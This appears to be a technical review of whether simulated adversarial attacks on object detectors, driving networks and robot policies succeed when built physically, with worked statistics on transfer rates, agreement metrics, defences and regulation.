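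The average hides a large failure against SSD, where the simulated ASR was 87% but the detector still found the model car in 70.5% of frames. Another attack in the same test, UPC, had a simulated ASR of 46% against YOLOv3, but YOLOv3 found the UPC model car slightly more often than the original one (67.0% of frames versus 62.5%). An attack's simulated success against a single detector could therefore almost entirely fail to carry over to the model car.

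The choice of what to print also affects the comparison. The PAV-Camou team printed the version that had scored best in simulation, so selection bias, which also inflates an optimiser's own score, may explain some of the drop from 90% to 73%. Several rival attacks, including FCA, have no flat pattern to print, so the team printed rendered images of the car and cut out the textured parts. This may have weakened those attacks and accounted for part of PAV-Camou's lead over them in the physical tests.

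### What a model car changes

A 1:18 model half a metre from the camera fills as much of the picture as a full-size car 9 metres away, and every panel appears at the correct angle. But printing errors don't shrink with the car, so a sticker 1 millimetre out of place on the model is equivalent to an 18-millimetre error on the full-size car. This could make a camouflage seem less effective than it would be at full size.

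Other differences help the attacker or have effects that are hard to predict. A stationary model under a nearby camera has no motion blur. The JMOF team printed on matte film, which avoids most of the reflections from a real car's clear coat. Indoor light can be uneven in a way that sunlight never is. A lamp one metre from the near end of a 26-centimetre model gives that end about 1.6 times as much light as the far end.

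Detectors may also recognise model cars less reliably than real ones. In the PAV-Camou test, YOLOv3 detected the model car without camouflage in only 62.5% of frames, and DINO in 58.0%. Such low baseline detection can inflate attack success rates, as it does on rendered images. Similar results in CARLA and on a model car could therefore mean that both overstate how well the attack would work on a real car.

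Taking many photographs doesn't make up for running few trials. Zhou and colleagues took 552 pictures per camouflage, but apparently of only one printed set each. The pictures show how the result varies with view and light, but not how it would vary with a second print or a less careful installer. The PAV-Camou frames come from a turntable, so neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

### Missing failures, and two published ones

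Researchers have little reason to write up a printed attack that failed. Suppose 20 attacks succeed in a simulator and 10 of them also succeed when built. If the 10 successes and only one of the failures are published, the published transfer rate is 10 out of 11, or 91%, while the true rate is 50%. Selection within a paper has a similar effect. For example, the JMOF paper compares several camouflages in CARLA but gives physical success rates only for its own.

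The post from Two Six Technologies is a rare exception. It describes an attempt to hide a person from an object detector with as little coloured duct tape as possible. A script placed simulated two-inch squares of tape on a photograph of a person, tied to points on the body so they stayed in the same places across images. An optimiser picked the most useful squares and repeated the process until the detector no longer found the person. When the design was taped onto real clothes and photographed, the attack failed.

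The post attributes the failure to differences in geometry and lighting. Every simulated square faced the camera, whereas the real tape followed the curves of the body, and the simulation had no shadows. Attaching about 70 small squares was also tedious, so the author tried larger pieces of cardboard and face masks covered in tape, hoping that stiff surfaces would face the camera. They did not stay in position, and the attack failed again.

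The simulation only drew flat squares on a photograph, so its failures are evidence against pasting rather than against CARLA or a good renderer. The post has no trial counts or control, and people bend in ways that cars don't. Still, better graphics alone wouldn't fix one weakness in the procedure. The optimiser stopped as soon as the detector failed to detect the person, which may have left the confidence only just below the threshold. A slight turn of the tape or a faint shadow could then have restored the detection.

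## Robots tested in both settings, and how agreement is measured

Tests on small robots provide the system-level comparisons that tests on cars lack, because the robots' failures do little harm. If an arm reaches for the wrong object or a model car leaves its track, someone resets it and runs the test again. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) report that their 1:16 car and its track cost about $500, and they allowed five minutes per test. Researchers can therefore let an attack run to its end in both settings and count how often the results match.

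### A textured object that lures a robot arm

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) attacked a visuomotor policy, a neural network that turns camera images directly into movements. The policy had to bring the robot's gripper to a target, such as a soup can. The attacker put another object on the table, with a texture that drew the gripper there instead. The camera was on the robot's wrist, so its view of the object changed as the arm moved. The team therefore used EOT to optimise the texture over views from the arm's simulated movements, starting with distant views and moving on to close ones. As in PAV-Camou, an ordinary simulator drew the scene and a differentiable renderer drew the adversarial texture.

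The simulated test had 500 episodes per setting, all from starting positions where the policy succeeds without the attack. For the physical test, the team put textures on a real cube and cylinder and ran 30 trials with each in two environments. The target was a soup can in environment A and a cube-shaped object in B. In the table, ASR is the share of trials in which the gripper failed to reach its target, and "lured" is the share in which it went to the adversarial object.

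| Environment and object | ASR in simulation | ASR on the robot | Lured in simulation | Lured on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cube | 80.6% | 73.3% | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| A, cylinder | 84.6% | 76.7% | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| B, cube | 83.0% | 60.0% | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| B, cylinder | 85.4% | 63.3% | 75.4% | 53.3% |

Averaged over the two objects, the ASR fell from 82.6% in simulation to 75.0% on the robot in environment A, and from 84.2% to 61.7% in environment B. With 60 real trials per environment, the margin of error is 11 to 12 points, so the drop in B is clear but the drop in A could be chance. The simulated rates differed by only 1.6 points between environments, which gave almost no indication of the 13.3-point gap on the robot. The cylinder scored higher than the cube in every column, but its lead in ASR on the robot was only one trial out of 30 in each environment.

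Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to lighting, shadows and print quality. In environment A, the real ASR was 67% to 73% under steady dim or bright light, but fell to 50% when the light changed during the movement. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) suggests that a real arm's smoothed trajectories and mechanical redundancy also partly compensate for bad decisions, whereas in simulation a misled policy fails quickly.

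The physical test had no plain cube or cylinder as a control, and the paper gives no success rate for the real arm without an attack. Any ordinary failure therefore counts towards the ASR. Such failures can be common. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a real arm completed two tasks in only 72% and 58% of 50 trials without a patch, and in 12% and 8% with the adversarial patch. In simulated tests in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), even an ordinary patch raised the failure rate from 23.5% to 39.5%.

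The "lured" columns are less exposed to this problem, since clumsiness alone is unlikely to bring an arm to the adversarial object. Lee and colleagues' simulations also include a rough control, a bottle with a texture optimised to disrupt the policy but not to attract the gripper. This bottle caused failures in 15% of episodes and lured the gripper in almost none, whereas the full attack on the same bottle caused failures in 82% and lured the gripper in 80%. At least in simulation, the presence of a strangely patterned object explains little of the effect.

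### Sixty perturbations on a rover

In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) ran a larger comparison with a small rover that follows a taped track. A neural network turns each camera image into a speed and a turning rate. The attack adds random noise to at most ten small circles, which together cover less than 10% of the image's pixels and stay fixed in the image while the rover drives. They searched for circles that changed the steering as much as possible across 51 representative images while altering few pixels.

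The researchers describe the noise as a change to the camera input, though they don't explain how they added it on the real rover. They mention no printed object, so this isn't a physical attack in the usual sense. The comparison tests the driving loop, including the network, motors, wheels and track, but not whether a simulator correctly handles ink, gloss or the optical blurring of a pattern.

The team first tested 600 perturbations in Gazebo, an open-source robot simulator. They then chose 60 for the real rover based on the simulated outcome. Thirty had sent the simulated rover off its track, with equal numbers of early, intermediate and late failures. The other 30 had not, and these ranged from few altered pixels to many. Each perturbation had two runs in Gazebo and one on the rover. Comparing each simulated run with the physical one gives 120 comparisons:

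| Result in Gazebo | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

Precision is the share of simulated failures that also happen in reality. Recall is the share of real failures that the simulation found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{58}{58+3} \approx 0.95, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{58}{58+28} \approx 0.67$$

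Neither formula uses the 31 comparisons in which the rover stayed on the track in both settings, so neither measures how often the real rover fails after a simulated pass. It failed after 28 of the 59 passes in Gazebo, or 47%.

Precision also has to be compared with the overall failure rate. The 86 failures in the table correspond to 43 of the 60 physical runs, so the rover left its track 72% of the time. Predicting failure for every perturbation would have given a precision of 0.72 and perfect recall. Gazebo did add information, because the real rover left its track 95% of the time when the simulated rover failed and 47% of the time when it passed, though 47% is still a high failure rate for perturbations that passed in simulation.

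### How the sampling changes recall

The recall of 0.67 depends on the decision to test equal numbers of simulated failures and passes. Let $q$ be the share of perturbations that fail in simulation. If the risks after a failure and after a pass stay at 95.1% and 47.5%, then

$$\text{recall}(q) = \frac{0.951\,q}{0.951\,q + 0.475\,(1-q)}$$

In the typical search run, 70% of the perturbations failed in Gazebo. With $q = 0.7$, recall rises to about 0.82. If only 10% had failed in Gazebo, recall would be 0.18, even with the same simulator and rover. Precision and the 47% don't change with $q$, so they are easier to apply to another set of attacks. The weighted recall is approximate because the team also spread its choices evenly over failure times and pixel counts.

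The 120 comparisons aren't independent, because each physical run appears in two of them. Treating the 59 simulated passes as independent gives a margin of error of 13 points around 47%. Those passes come from about 30 different perturbations, so a margin of 18 points is more realistic. By the same reasoning, the true precision could be as low as roughly 80%.

The simulated failures total 61, an odd number, so at least one perturbation must have failed in only one of its two Gazebo runs. The real rover might also have behaved differently on a second run. Without repeated physical runs, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement comes from the simulator and how much from chance variation in the physical tests.

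The tracks also had different shapes. The simulated one was a large oval, while the real one was U-shaped, with tighter turns and less room to recover. Sohail and colleagues chose different shapes to see whether the perturbations worked on more than one layout, and the high precision suggests that many did. But the difference makes the 28 missed failures harder to interpret, because some may come from camera noise or friction that Gazebo leaves out, and others from corners that the simulated rover never had to take. The real rover completed laps without perturbations before the tests, but the team didn't test it with randomly placed circles, so almost any perturbation might have made it fail on the tighter track.

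### The opposite pattern on a model car

Stocco and colleagues found that attacks failed more often in reality than in simulation. They built a virtual copy of their model car's track from a photograph and matched the virtual camera to the real one. Three driving networks then drove in both settings while software added an adversarial pattern to the camera images, either throughout the lap or only near a curve. This too is a test of the driving loop, without a printed object. The published counts for each network are enough to reconstruct the same matrix:

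| Result in simulation | Real car left the track | Real car stayed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Left the track | 22 | 10 |
| Stayed on the track | 0 | 4 |

Precision is 0.69 and recall is 1.00, compared with 0.95 and 0.67 for the rover. The perfect recall is weak evidence, because only four of the 36 simulated tests were passes, all from one network, which left few chances to observe a missed failure.

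Stocco and colleagues suggest that clean, predictable simulated images are easier to attack than noisy real ones. Another possible cause is that both the attack and the victim model differed between the two settings, because the researchers trained a separate network for each and computed the adversarial pattern from that network's own training images. Eight of the ten mismatches came from the Chauffeur network, whose real-world version may have learned to drive more robustly.

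The same project shows that a component-level comparison can miss differences in how the whole system behaves. In normal driving, the distributions of steering commands in the two settings showed no statistically significant difference, but the cars' positions on the track did differ, and the real car's path was less smooth.

Stocco and colleagues also tested ordinary image corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. The real car failed 25 of the 86 tests that the simulated car passed. The team measured each network's uncertainty in simulation by processing the same image several times with random parts of the network switched off and seeing how much the steering varied. The 42 passes with the highest uncertainty included 21 of the 25 real failures, and the other 44 included four. Researchers who can run only a few physical tests could start with these uncertain passes. It is unknown whether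 this works as well for attacks, because an attack can make a network steer wrongly while its measured uncertainty stays low.

### Differences in success rate

The simplest measure of agreement is the difference between the simulated and real failure rates, but opposite errors can cancel out. With Stocco and colleagues' image corruptions, the simulated cars failed in 197 of 285 tests (69%) and the real ones in 206 (72%). The rates differ by only three points, yet more than 40 individual tests ended differently in simulation and reality. Those mismatches may not matter for estimating an average failure rate, but they do matter for deciding whether a particular pattern is dangerous.

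The size of the gap also depends on the formula used to calculate it. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) placed a patterned sphere with a 3-centimetre radius in front of a two-armed robot. The robot was controlled by two vision-language-action models, RDT and Pi0, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The table gives average success on the five tasks run in both settings. The simulator results are from its easier mode, which has a clean tabletop.

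| Model and setting | Success without sphere | Success with sphere | Drop in points | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT, simulation | 58.0% | 26.6% | 31.4 | 54% |
| RDT, robot | 43.2% | 17.6% | 25.6 | 59% |
| Pi0, simulation | 75.8% | 37.2% | 38.6 | 51% |
| Pi0, robot | 60.2% | 28.4% | 31.8 | 53% |

Yang and colleagues divide the drop in success rate on the real robot, in percentage points, by the drop in simulation, and report that 81% to 82% of the attack's effect carried over to the real robot. But the real robot also succeeded less often without the attack, and the attack eliminated a slightly larger share of successes on the robot than in simulation.

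The choice of simulated scene matters even more. In the simulator's harder mode, with random lighting and clutter, the sphere eliminated 94% of RDT's successes on these tasks and 93% of Pi0's. The real attack looks much weaker than that. The team didn't test a plain sphere in either setting, and the paper doesn't give the number of real trials, so a difference of a few percentage points may be meaningless.

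### Correlation and what it leaves out

For perturbations that sent the rover off its track in both settings, Sohail and colleagues compared the time until failure. The Pearson correlation was 0.617, so perturbations that caused early failures in simulation tended to do so in reality. Like PASS's correlation for the stop sign, this one does not measure whether the absolute values match. The real rover generally failed sooner, which the team attributes to its tighter track.

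Sohail and colleagues conclude that the simulation preserved the ranking of the perturbations by severity. That overstates what 0.617 can show. If both sets of times follow a bell curve, the probability that two randomly chosen perturbations keep their order is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(0.617)}{\pi} \approx 0.71$$

The simulation would put nearly three pairs in ten in the wrong order, which is better than the five in ten expected from random guessing. The correlation also excludes every perturbation that failed in only one setting, and the simulator did worst on these.

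The published p-value, $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$, is consistent with 58 independent pairs, but according to the paper, the correlation covers 27 perturbations. With 27 pairs, the p-value would be about 0.0006. That is still strong evidence of some relationship, but the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about 0.3 to 0.8.

### Rankings and the cost of getting them wrong

Spearman correlation measures how well a simulator preserves a ranking. It replaces each score with its rank and then computes the ordinary correlation, so ranking errors of the same size count equally, however large the performance differences behind them.

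Suppose three attacks have real success rates of 70%, 68% and 20%. One simulator swaps the top two in its ranking, and another swaps the bottom two. Both rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.5 with the real one. The first swap hardly matters, since the two attacks are almost equally dangerous. The second would lead a researcher to neglect an attack that works 68% of the time in favour of one that works 20%.

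Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) takes this cost into account. If $r_i$ is the real success rate of attack $i$ and $N$ the number of attacks, then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; v_{ij}$$

where $v_{ij} = |r_i - r_j|$ if the simulator puts attacks $i$ and $j$ in the wrong order and zero if it doesn't. In the example, swapping the top two gives $(0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3$, or about 0.01. Swapping the bottom two gives $(0 + 0.48 + 0.48)/3 = 0.32$. Zero is a perfect score, but a low MMRV can also mean that the attacks had similar real success rates, so that no mistake could cost much.

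*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) applies these measures to five vision-language-action models rather than to attacks. The researchers ran up to nine tabletop tasks in three simulators and on a real arm, with 11,800 simulated trials and 1,115 real ones. They made non-adversarial changes to the scene's appearance, the object layout, the instruction's wording or the object to be handled. The table shows how well each simulator ranked the five models.

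| Simulator | Spearman, appearance | MMRV, appearance | Spearman, wording | Average Spearman | Average MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.188 | 1.00 | 0.575 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.102 | 0.20 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.046 | 0.60 | 0.700 | 0.030 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the models matched the real one perfectly when the wording changed, but had no relation to it when the appearance changed. Good agreement on one kind of test is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another, and an adversarial texture differs more from all of these changes than they differ from each other. For changes in appearance, the best simulator also depends on the measure used. SIMPLER has a higher Spearman correlation than REALM, but the models that REALM misranks perform more alike in reality.

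With only five models, a ranking can agree well with the real order by chance. Of the 120 possible orders, 14 have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with the real order, so a random guess would do that well about one time in nine. The real order is also uncertain, because each model had only about 45 real trials per kind of change. With that many trials, a model that is truly ten percentage points better than another would come out behind in roughly one comparison in six.

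The study also tests whether the same changes do the most harm in simulation and on the real arm. It gives each model's least harmful change a score of 0 and its most harmful a score of 1. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects were the most harmful (1.00 on average), followed by layout (0.68), wording (0.24) and appearance (0.01). The order was the same in REALM, but in VLA-Arena layout was the most harmful. The equivalent for attacks would be to rank distance, angle and light by how much they weaken a pattern, and check whether the order is the same in both settings. This scaling hides the size of the effect, so a simulator in which the worst change lowers performance by three points can match a real test in which it lowers performance by forty.

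Training the models further on a small amount of REALM data improved the agreement, raising the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and lowering MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, simulated and real results agreed less about which changes do the most harm than they did with no extra training, perhaps because the models had memorised the simulated tasks. This fits the earlier concern that a detector retrained on CARLA may become too confident about CARLA's cars. Researchers therefore need real results to choose the amount of retraining, and they should check that choice on models or attacks that were not used to make it.

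## What a simulated success or failure shows

A simulated attack test can support two quite different conclusions: that a system can be fooled, or that it is robust. Let $B$ be the attacks that someone could build and $C$ the conditions that a vehicle could meet on the road. Then

$$\text{can be fooled:}\quad \exists\, a \in B,\ c \in C:\ a \text{ works in } c$$

$$\text{robust:}\quad \forall\, a \in B,\ c \in C:\ a \text{ fails in } c$$

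Proving that a car can be fooled takes much less evidence than proving that it is robust. One patched stop sign that the car ignores on a real road is enough to prove that it can be fooled. To prove that it is robust, a tester would have to rule out every patch, object and laser signal, in every light and from every angle. Even the weaker claim that attacks rarely work covers attacks that nobody has tried.

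After a simulated success, the tester only has to show that one result would carry over to the road. A series of simulated failures requires more evidence, because the tester has to show that every result would carry over and that the untested attacks would also have failed.

### From a simulated success to a real weakness

A simulated success is good evidence that a system can be fooled if it meets four conditions:

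- Someone could build the object. A car that looks like grass from above and like normal paint from the side, as in *ComplicitSplat*, doesn't qualify.
- The victim model is the deployed one, not a version retrained on simulator images.
- A control object has much less effect. In CARLA's lidar scans, a plain sphere did as much damage to most detectors as the optimised shape.
- The effect survives in a second renderer that the optimiser never used, because an optimiser favours patterns that its own renderer overrates.

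The second renderer made a large difference to one attack. *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested stickers on a simulated vehicle and a simulated warplane. A random search, using images from a simple renderer called Open3D, chose the size, position and picture for each of 5 to 15 stickers. The pictures were animals, cartoons or adversarial patches from earlier research. The team then loaded the finished textures into Unreal and moved a camera around each object.

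The table gives the share of images in which a detector still found the object, averaged over four detectors. CAC is another team's existing camouflage, which Wang and colleagues reused.

| Texture | Vehicle, Open3D | Vehicle, Unreal | Warplane, Open3D | Warplane, Unreal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| Animal stickers | 48% | 79% | 53% | 99% |
| Cartoon stickers | 38% | 67% | 36% | 87% |
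| Adversarial-patch stickers | 21% | 59% | 9% | 10% |
| CAC | 32% | 31% | Not tested | Not tested |

On the vehicle, all three kinds of sticker lost more than half their effect in Unreal, while CAC lost almost none and moved from second place to first. This would be expected if the search had partly fitted its layouts to Open3D's images, but the camera path and background also changed.

On the warplane, the adversarial-patch stickers worked equally well in Open3D and Unreal, but the animal stickers hid the plane in nearly half of the Open3D images and only 1% of the Unreal images. A researcher with only Open3D would have reported both kinds of sticker as successes. The study has no random layout as a control, but the animal stickers in Unreal come close to being one. The detectors still found the warplane when it was covered with animal pictures, so the patches' effect in Unreal can't come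 from clutter alone.

An attack that meets all four conditions is worth building. Someone still has to build it, because two renderers can share a fault.

### Rendered results that papers call physical

Wang and colleagues state that they treat the simulated attack as the physical one. They argue that other teams can't easily reproduce a physical test done in one place, whereas anyone can load a texture into the same Unreal scene. That is a good reason to share a simulator, but the results are still simulated. They describe their experiments as covering "digital and physical conditions", where "digital" means rendered in Open3D and "physical" means rendered in Unreal. Readers could therefore mistake a useful comparison of two renderers for a comparison of simulated and real-world tests.

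*Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) uses "physical" for an attack even further from a road test. It attacks four planners, networks that choose the car's path from a fixed set of candidates, on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives. In the "physical" attack, software pastes a patch into the recorded camera image, centred on the nearest vehicle 5 to 10 metres away. The patch is half as wide and half as tall as the box around that vehicle.

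Nobody could build this patch as tested, because it changes its physical size to suit each vehicle, moves to whichever vehicle is nearest, and has no shadows or gloss. The team also optimised a separate patch for each recorded drive and tested it on scenes from the same drive, so an attacker would need the recording in advance.

Bouzidi and colleagues left the victim models unchanged and included a random patch as a control, both improvements on usual practice. The control shows that their attack success rate (ASR) is nearly meaningless here, because it counts even the smallest drop in the driving score as a success.

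| Planner | ASR, random patch | ASR, optimised patch | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 44.8% | 68.7% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 55.2% | 61.2% | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 47.8% | 50.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 41.8% | 52.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

A harmless change that raises or lowers the score at random would have an ASR of about 50%. The ASRs all fit counts out of 67, presumably the number of drives, so on GTRS-Aug the optimised patch succeeded in only two more drives than the random one. But it more than tripled that planner's collision rate, which the random patch left unchanged. Collisions are therefore the better measure. By that measure, the optimised patch clearly affects three of the four planners, but the evidence for GTRS-DP is weak.

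NAVSIM calculates even the collisions, by working out where a planned path would lead. The planner never receives new images from the positions it would reach, so it can't correct itself. The results of Bouzidi and colleagues support the claim that a pattern pasted onto a nearby vehicle can make these planners choose worse paths. That is narrower than their conclusion that universal physical patches are "a realistic and meaningful safety threat". A printed sticker might have the same effect, but this experiment includes no print, paint or real light on the patch.

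Researchers would avoid the confusion by calling a result physical only if the attacking object or signal itself reached a real sensor. By that rule, both papers report simulated attacks.

### What 300 failures can and can't rule out

An attack may fail in simulation because the search for an adversarial pattern was too weak. For example, REAP's shared patches did much worse against one hardened detector than patches made for a single sign. It may also fail because the renderer degraded a pattern that would have worked in print, for instance by drawing the whole sign only ten pixels wide.

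Testers can check the renderer by loading a pattern known to work when printed. If it fails in the simulator, other simulated failures are weak evidence that a pattern would fail in print. To check the search, testers can run it against a model with a known weakness and see whether it finds an attack.

Suppose that the simulator and search pass these checks, and that a patch then fails in 300 simulated trials, each with a randomly drawn position, light and traffic. If the patch's true success rate in the simulator is $p$, the chance of 300 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

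$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

So the success rate is probably below 1%. This assumes independent trials, so exact repeats of one scene count only once.

The 1% applies only to this patch, and only to the mix of conditions that the simulator draws from. Let $q_{\text{sim}}(c)$ and $q_{\text{real}}(c)$ be the frequency of condition $c$ in the simulator and on the road, and $s(c)$ the patch's success rate in that condition. Assume that the simulator gets $s(c)$ exactly right, and that no condition is more than $w$ times as common on the road as in the simulator. Then

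$$p_{\text{real}} = \sum_c q_{\text{real}}(c)\, s(c) \;\le\; w \sum_c q_{\text{sim}}(c)\, s(c) = w\, p_{\text{sim}}$$

For example, suppose the patch works whenever a low sun lights it from the side, and never otherwise. Low sun makes up 0.5% of the simulated trials but 10% of trips on a winter commute, so $w$ is 20 and the upper bound on the road is 20%, not 1%. Although the patch works on one winter trip in ten, the chance that it never works in 300 simulated trials is $0.995^{300}$, or 22%. If the simulator never samples a low sun, the trials give no upper bound for the road.

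An attacker can also choose conditions that favor the attack more than average ones do. Someone who knows that the patch needs a low sun can choose a street where the evening light falls on the sign. Even a true failure rate of 1% could mean ten failures a day at a junction that 1,000 such cars pass each day.

Testing more patches gives only limited assurance. If 300 different patches from one optimiser all fail, then by the same formula, probably fewer than 1% of that optimiser's patches work under the test conditions. An attacker who can make 1,000 of them might still find several that work, and another optimiser might produce far better ones.

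### Defences tested only in CARLA

Claiming that a defence works means claiming that it is robust, because it has to work against attacks its designers haven't seen. *CARLA-GEAR*, by Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, presents a tool for testing defences against adversarial patches in CARLA. The tool puts patches on billboards or the back of a truck and renders each view with an optimised patch, a random patch and no patch, keeping the rest of the scene the same. The published datasets cover ten situations, with 50 test images for each version.

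The team compared three patch-detection methods by AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 50%. The methods did well in most situations but poorly on two of the billboards and the truck. The team also tested two defences that mask or smooth the suspected patch before the model processes the image. In several situations where the patch had little effect on a segmentation model, the defence itself lowered the model's accuracy.

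The bad results are more useful because they identify specific scenes in which a defence may fail, and someone could test the truck scene with a real truck. The good results are harder to interpret because a weak search for attacks can make a defence look strong. Nesti and colleagues left out defence-aware attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and optimises against it. One of their defences smooths areas of fine detail, and others detect unusually strong signals inside the network. An attacker could add a penalty for fine detail or for strong signals to the optimisation.

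The choice of clean images may also make the detection methods look better than they are, because the AUROC compares optimised patches with billboards that have no patch. A method that flags every colourful poster would score well, but on a real street it would flag ordinary advertisements. Replacing the clean images with the random-patch images already in the datasets would check for this.

The victim models and the weather also limit the results. The team adjusted the normalisation settings of three of the seven networks to suit CARLA's images, so those three differ slightly from the original models. The weather tests excluded night, fog and heavy rain because the networks had not been trained on them. The team ran the main experiments at clear noon, after finding that the five milder settings made little difference to the attacks. This is reasonable for a first comparison of defences,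 but it omits many conditions in which a defence would have to work.

Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not generalise because CARLA's images differ from real ones. They describe the datasets as a first step towards a benchmark for real-world robustness.

### The case for trusting the simulator

Shen and colleagues make the strongest argument for relying mainly on simulation. A real autonomous test vehicle costs about $250,000, which most academic groups can't afford, so without a simulator they often couldn't run a driving test at all. Shen and colleagues give three reasons why a simulator's imperfections are tolerable. Attack results in their simulator correlated strongly with those on a real road. Simulators keep improving because the whole industry needs them. And a simulator is one more environment that a practical attack or defence should be able to handle.

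The last argument works better for successes than for failures. An attack made elsewhere that also works in a simulator has passed an additional test, as the warplane stickers did in Unreal. *ShapeShifter*, which came from real printed signs, is another example. But many camouflages are both optimised and tested in CARLA, so testing them there doesn't add another environment.

The argument is too strict for failures, because an attacker needs the patch to work only on a road. A tester who dismisses every attack that fails in simulation will dismiss some that work on a road. In the rover experiment, nearly half of the perturbations that appeared harmless in simulation sent the real rover off its track.

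The evidence on fidelity is also too narrow to support the argument fully. Shen and colleagues limit their claim to representative attacks of the time, and their road test used one printed stop sign. A simulator that reproduces a flat sign well may still simulate a glossy bonnet or a jammed lidar inaccurately. Their design allows for this by keeping real vehicles for calibrating the simulator and for tests that are easy to set up safely.

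### The case for doubting simulated threats

Sceptics can argue that a simulated success is more likely to be a false alarm than a threat, since several physical tests have been disappointing. Nesti and colleagues' earlier printed poster seemed weaker than their simulated billboards, and 28 of 30 sign attacks on four production cars failed. Results from optimisation also overestimate a pattern's effect, which printing, blur and distance usually weaken further.

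Even when a system is vulnerable, most of the attacks that succeed against it in simulation might not work physically. Suppose researchers design 200 attacks on a detector, of which 20 would work if someone built them. In simulation, 18 of those 20 succeed, but so do 54 of the 180 that wouldn't work, so 54 of the 72 simulated successes are false.

| Result in simulation | Would work when built | Would fail when built |
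|---|---|---|
| Success | 18 | 54 |
| Failure | 2 | 126 |

Three quarters of the simulated successes are false alarms, so the sceptic is right to doubt any one of them. But 20 of the attacks do fool the detector, and building a handful of the 72 apparent successes would probably reveal one that works. The simulator can therefore be useful for finding weaknesses even though most of its successes are false. The simulated failures look far more reliable, since 126 of 128 are correct, but they don't prove that the detector is robust. Even if a manufacturer fixed every weakness behind the 72 successes, two working attacks could remain.

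Like a simulated failure, a weak physical result shows the limits only of the attacks that someone tried. Shen and colleagues recall a 2017 paper that claimed there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles, a year before physical attacks on detectors succeeded. SysAdv later made a failed stop-sign attack work by sampling distances differently.

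The sceptics' case would be stronger if physical tests used the best available search for patches. A team could photograph the actual street with the same camera used in the test, optimise a patch for that scene, print it, and revise it after each failure. If several teams did this and kept failing, their results would be much better evidence than a few failures with patches made for other detectors.

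### Official rules on virtual tests

Regulators also have to decide how far to trust simulated results. On 24 June 2026, a vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (Global Issues, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must ensure that their test environments, including virtual tools, "meet strict credibility criteria". They must support their safety case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human.

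The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* adds that the rules don't cover driver-assistance systems, so they exclude many of the cars now on the road. It quotes an official who expects the rules to take effect in January 2027, whereas WAM gave a date about a month after adoption. The difference may be because the forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements.

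Neither WAM nor The Korea Herald mentions deliberate attacks on perception, so their accounts don't establish whether a manufacturer has to test for patches or laser spoofing, or whether the credibility criteria apply to such tests.

A simulator can be credible for ordinary driving without being credible for attacks. A manufacturer might validate it by comparing braking distances, lane positions and detection rates on a track with the same measurements in simulation. If the detector finds ordinary signs equally often in both, the simulator is probably good enough for ordinary signs. That result may not carry over to an optimised patch, because its designer has searched for a pattern that the detector handles badly, and that pattern may depend on colours or edges that no ordinary sign has. To validate the simulator for attacks, the manufacturer would need to test printed attacks and plain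 control objects on the track, and matching versions of both in simulation.

WAM reports that manufacturers must also monitor how their vehicles perform after deployment, and that each vehicle must record safety-relevant data. These two requirements could provide evidence that no simulator can. If a patch or a laser fools one of these vehicles, the recording could help establish what happened. A single confirmed case would show that the system can be fooled, regardless of its results in simulation.
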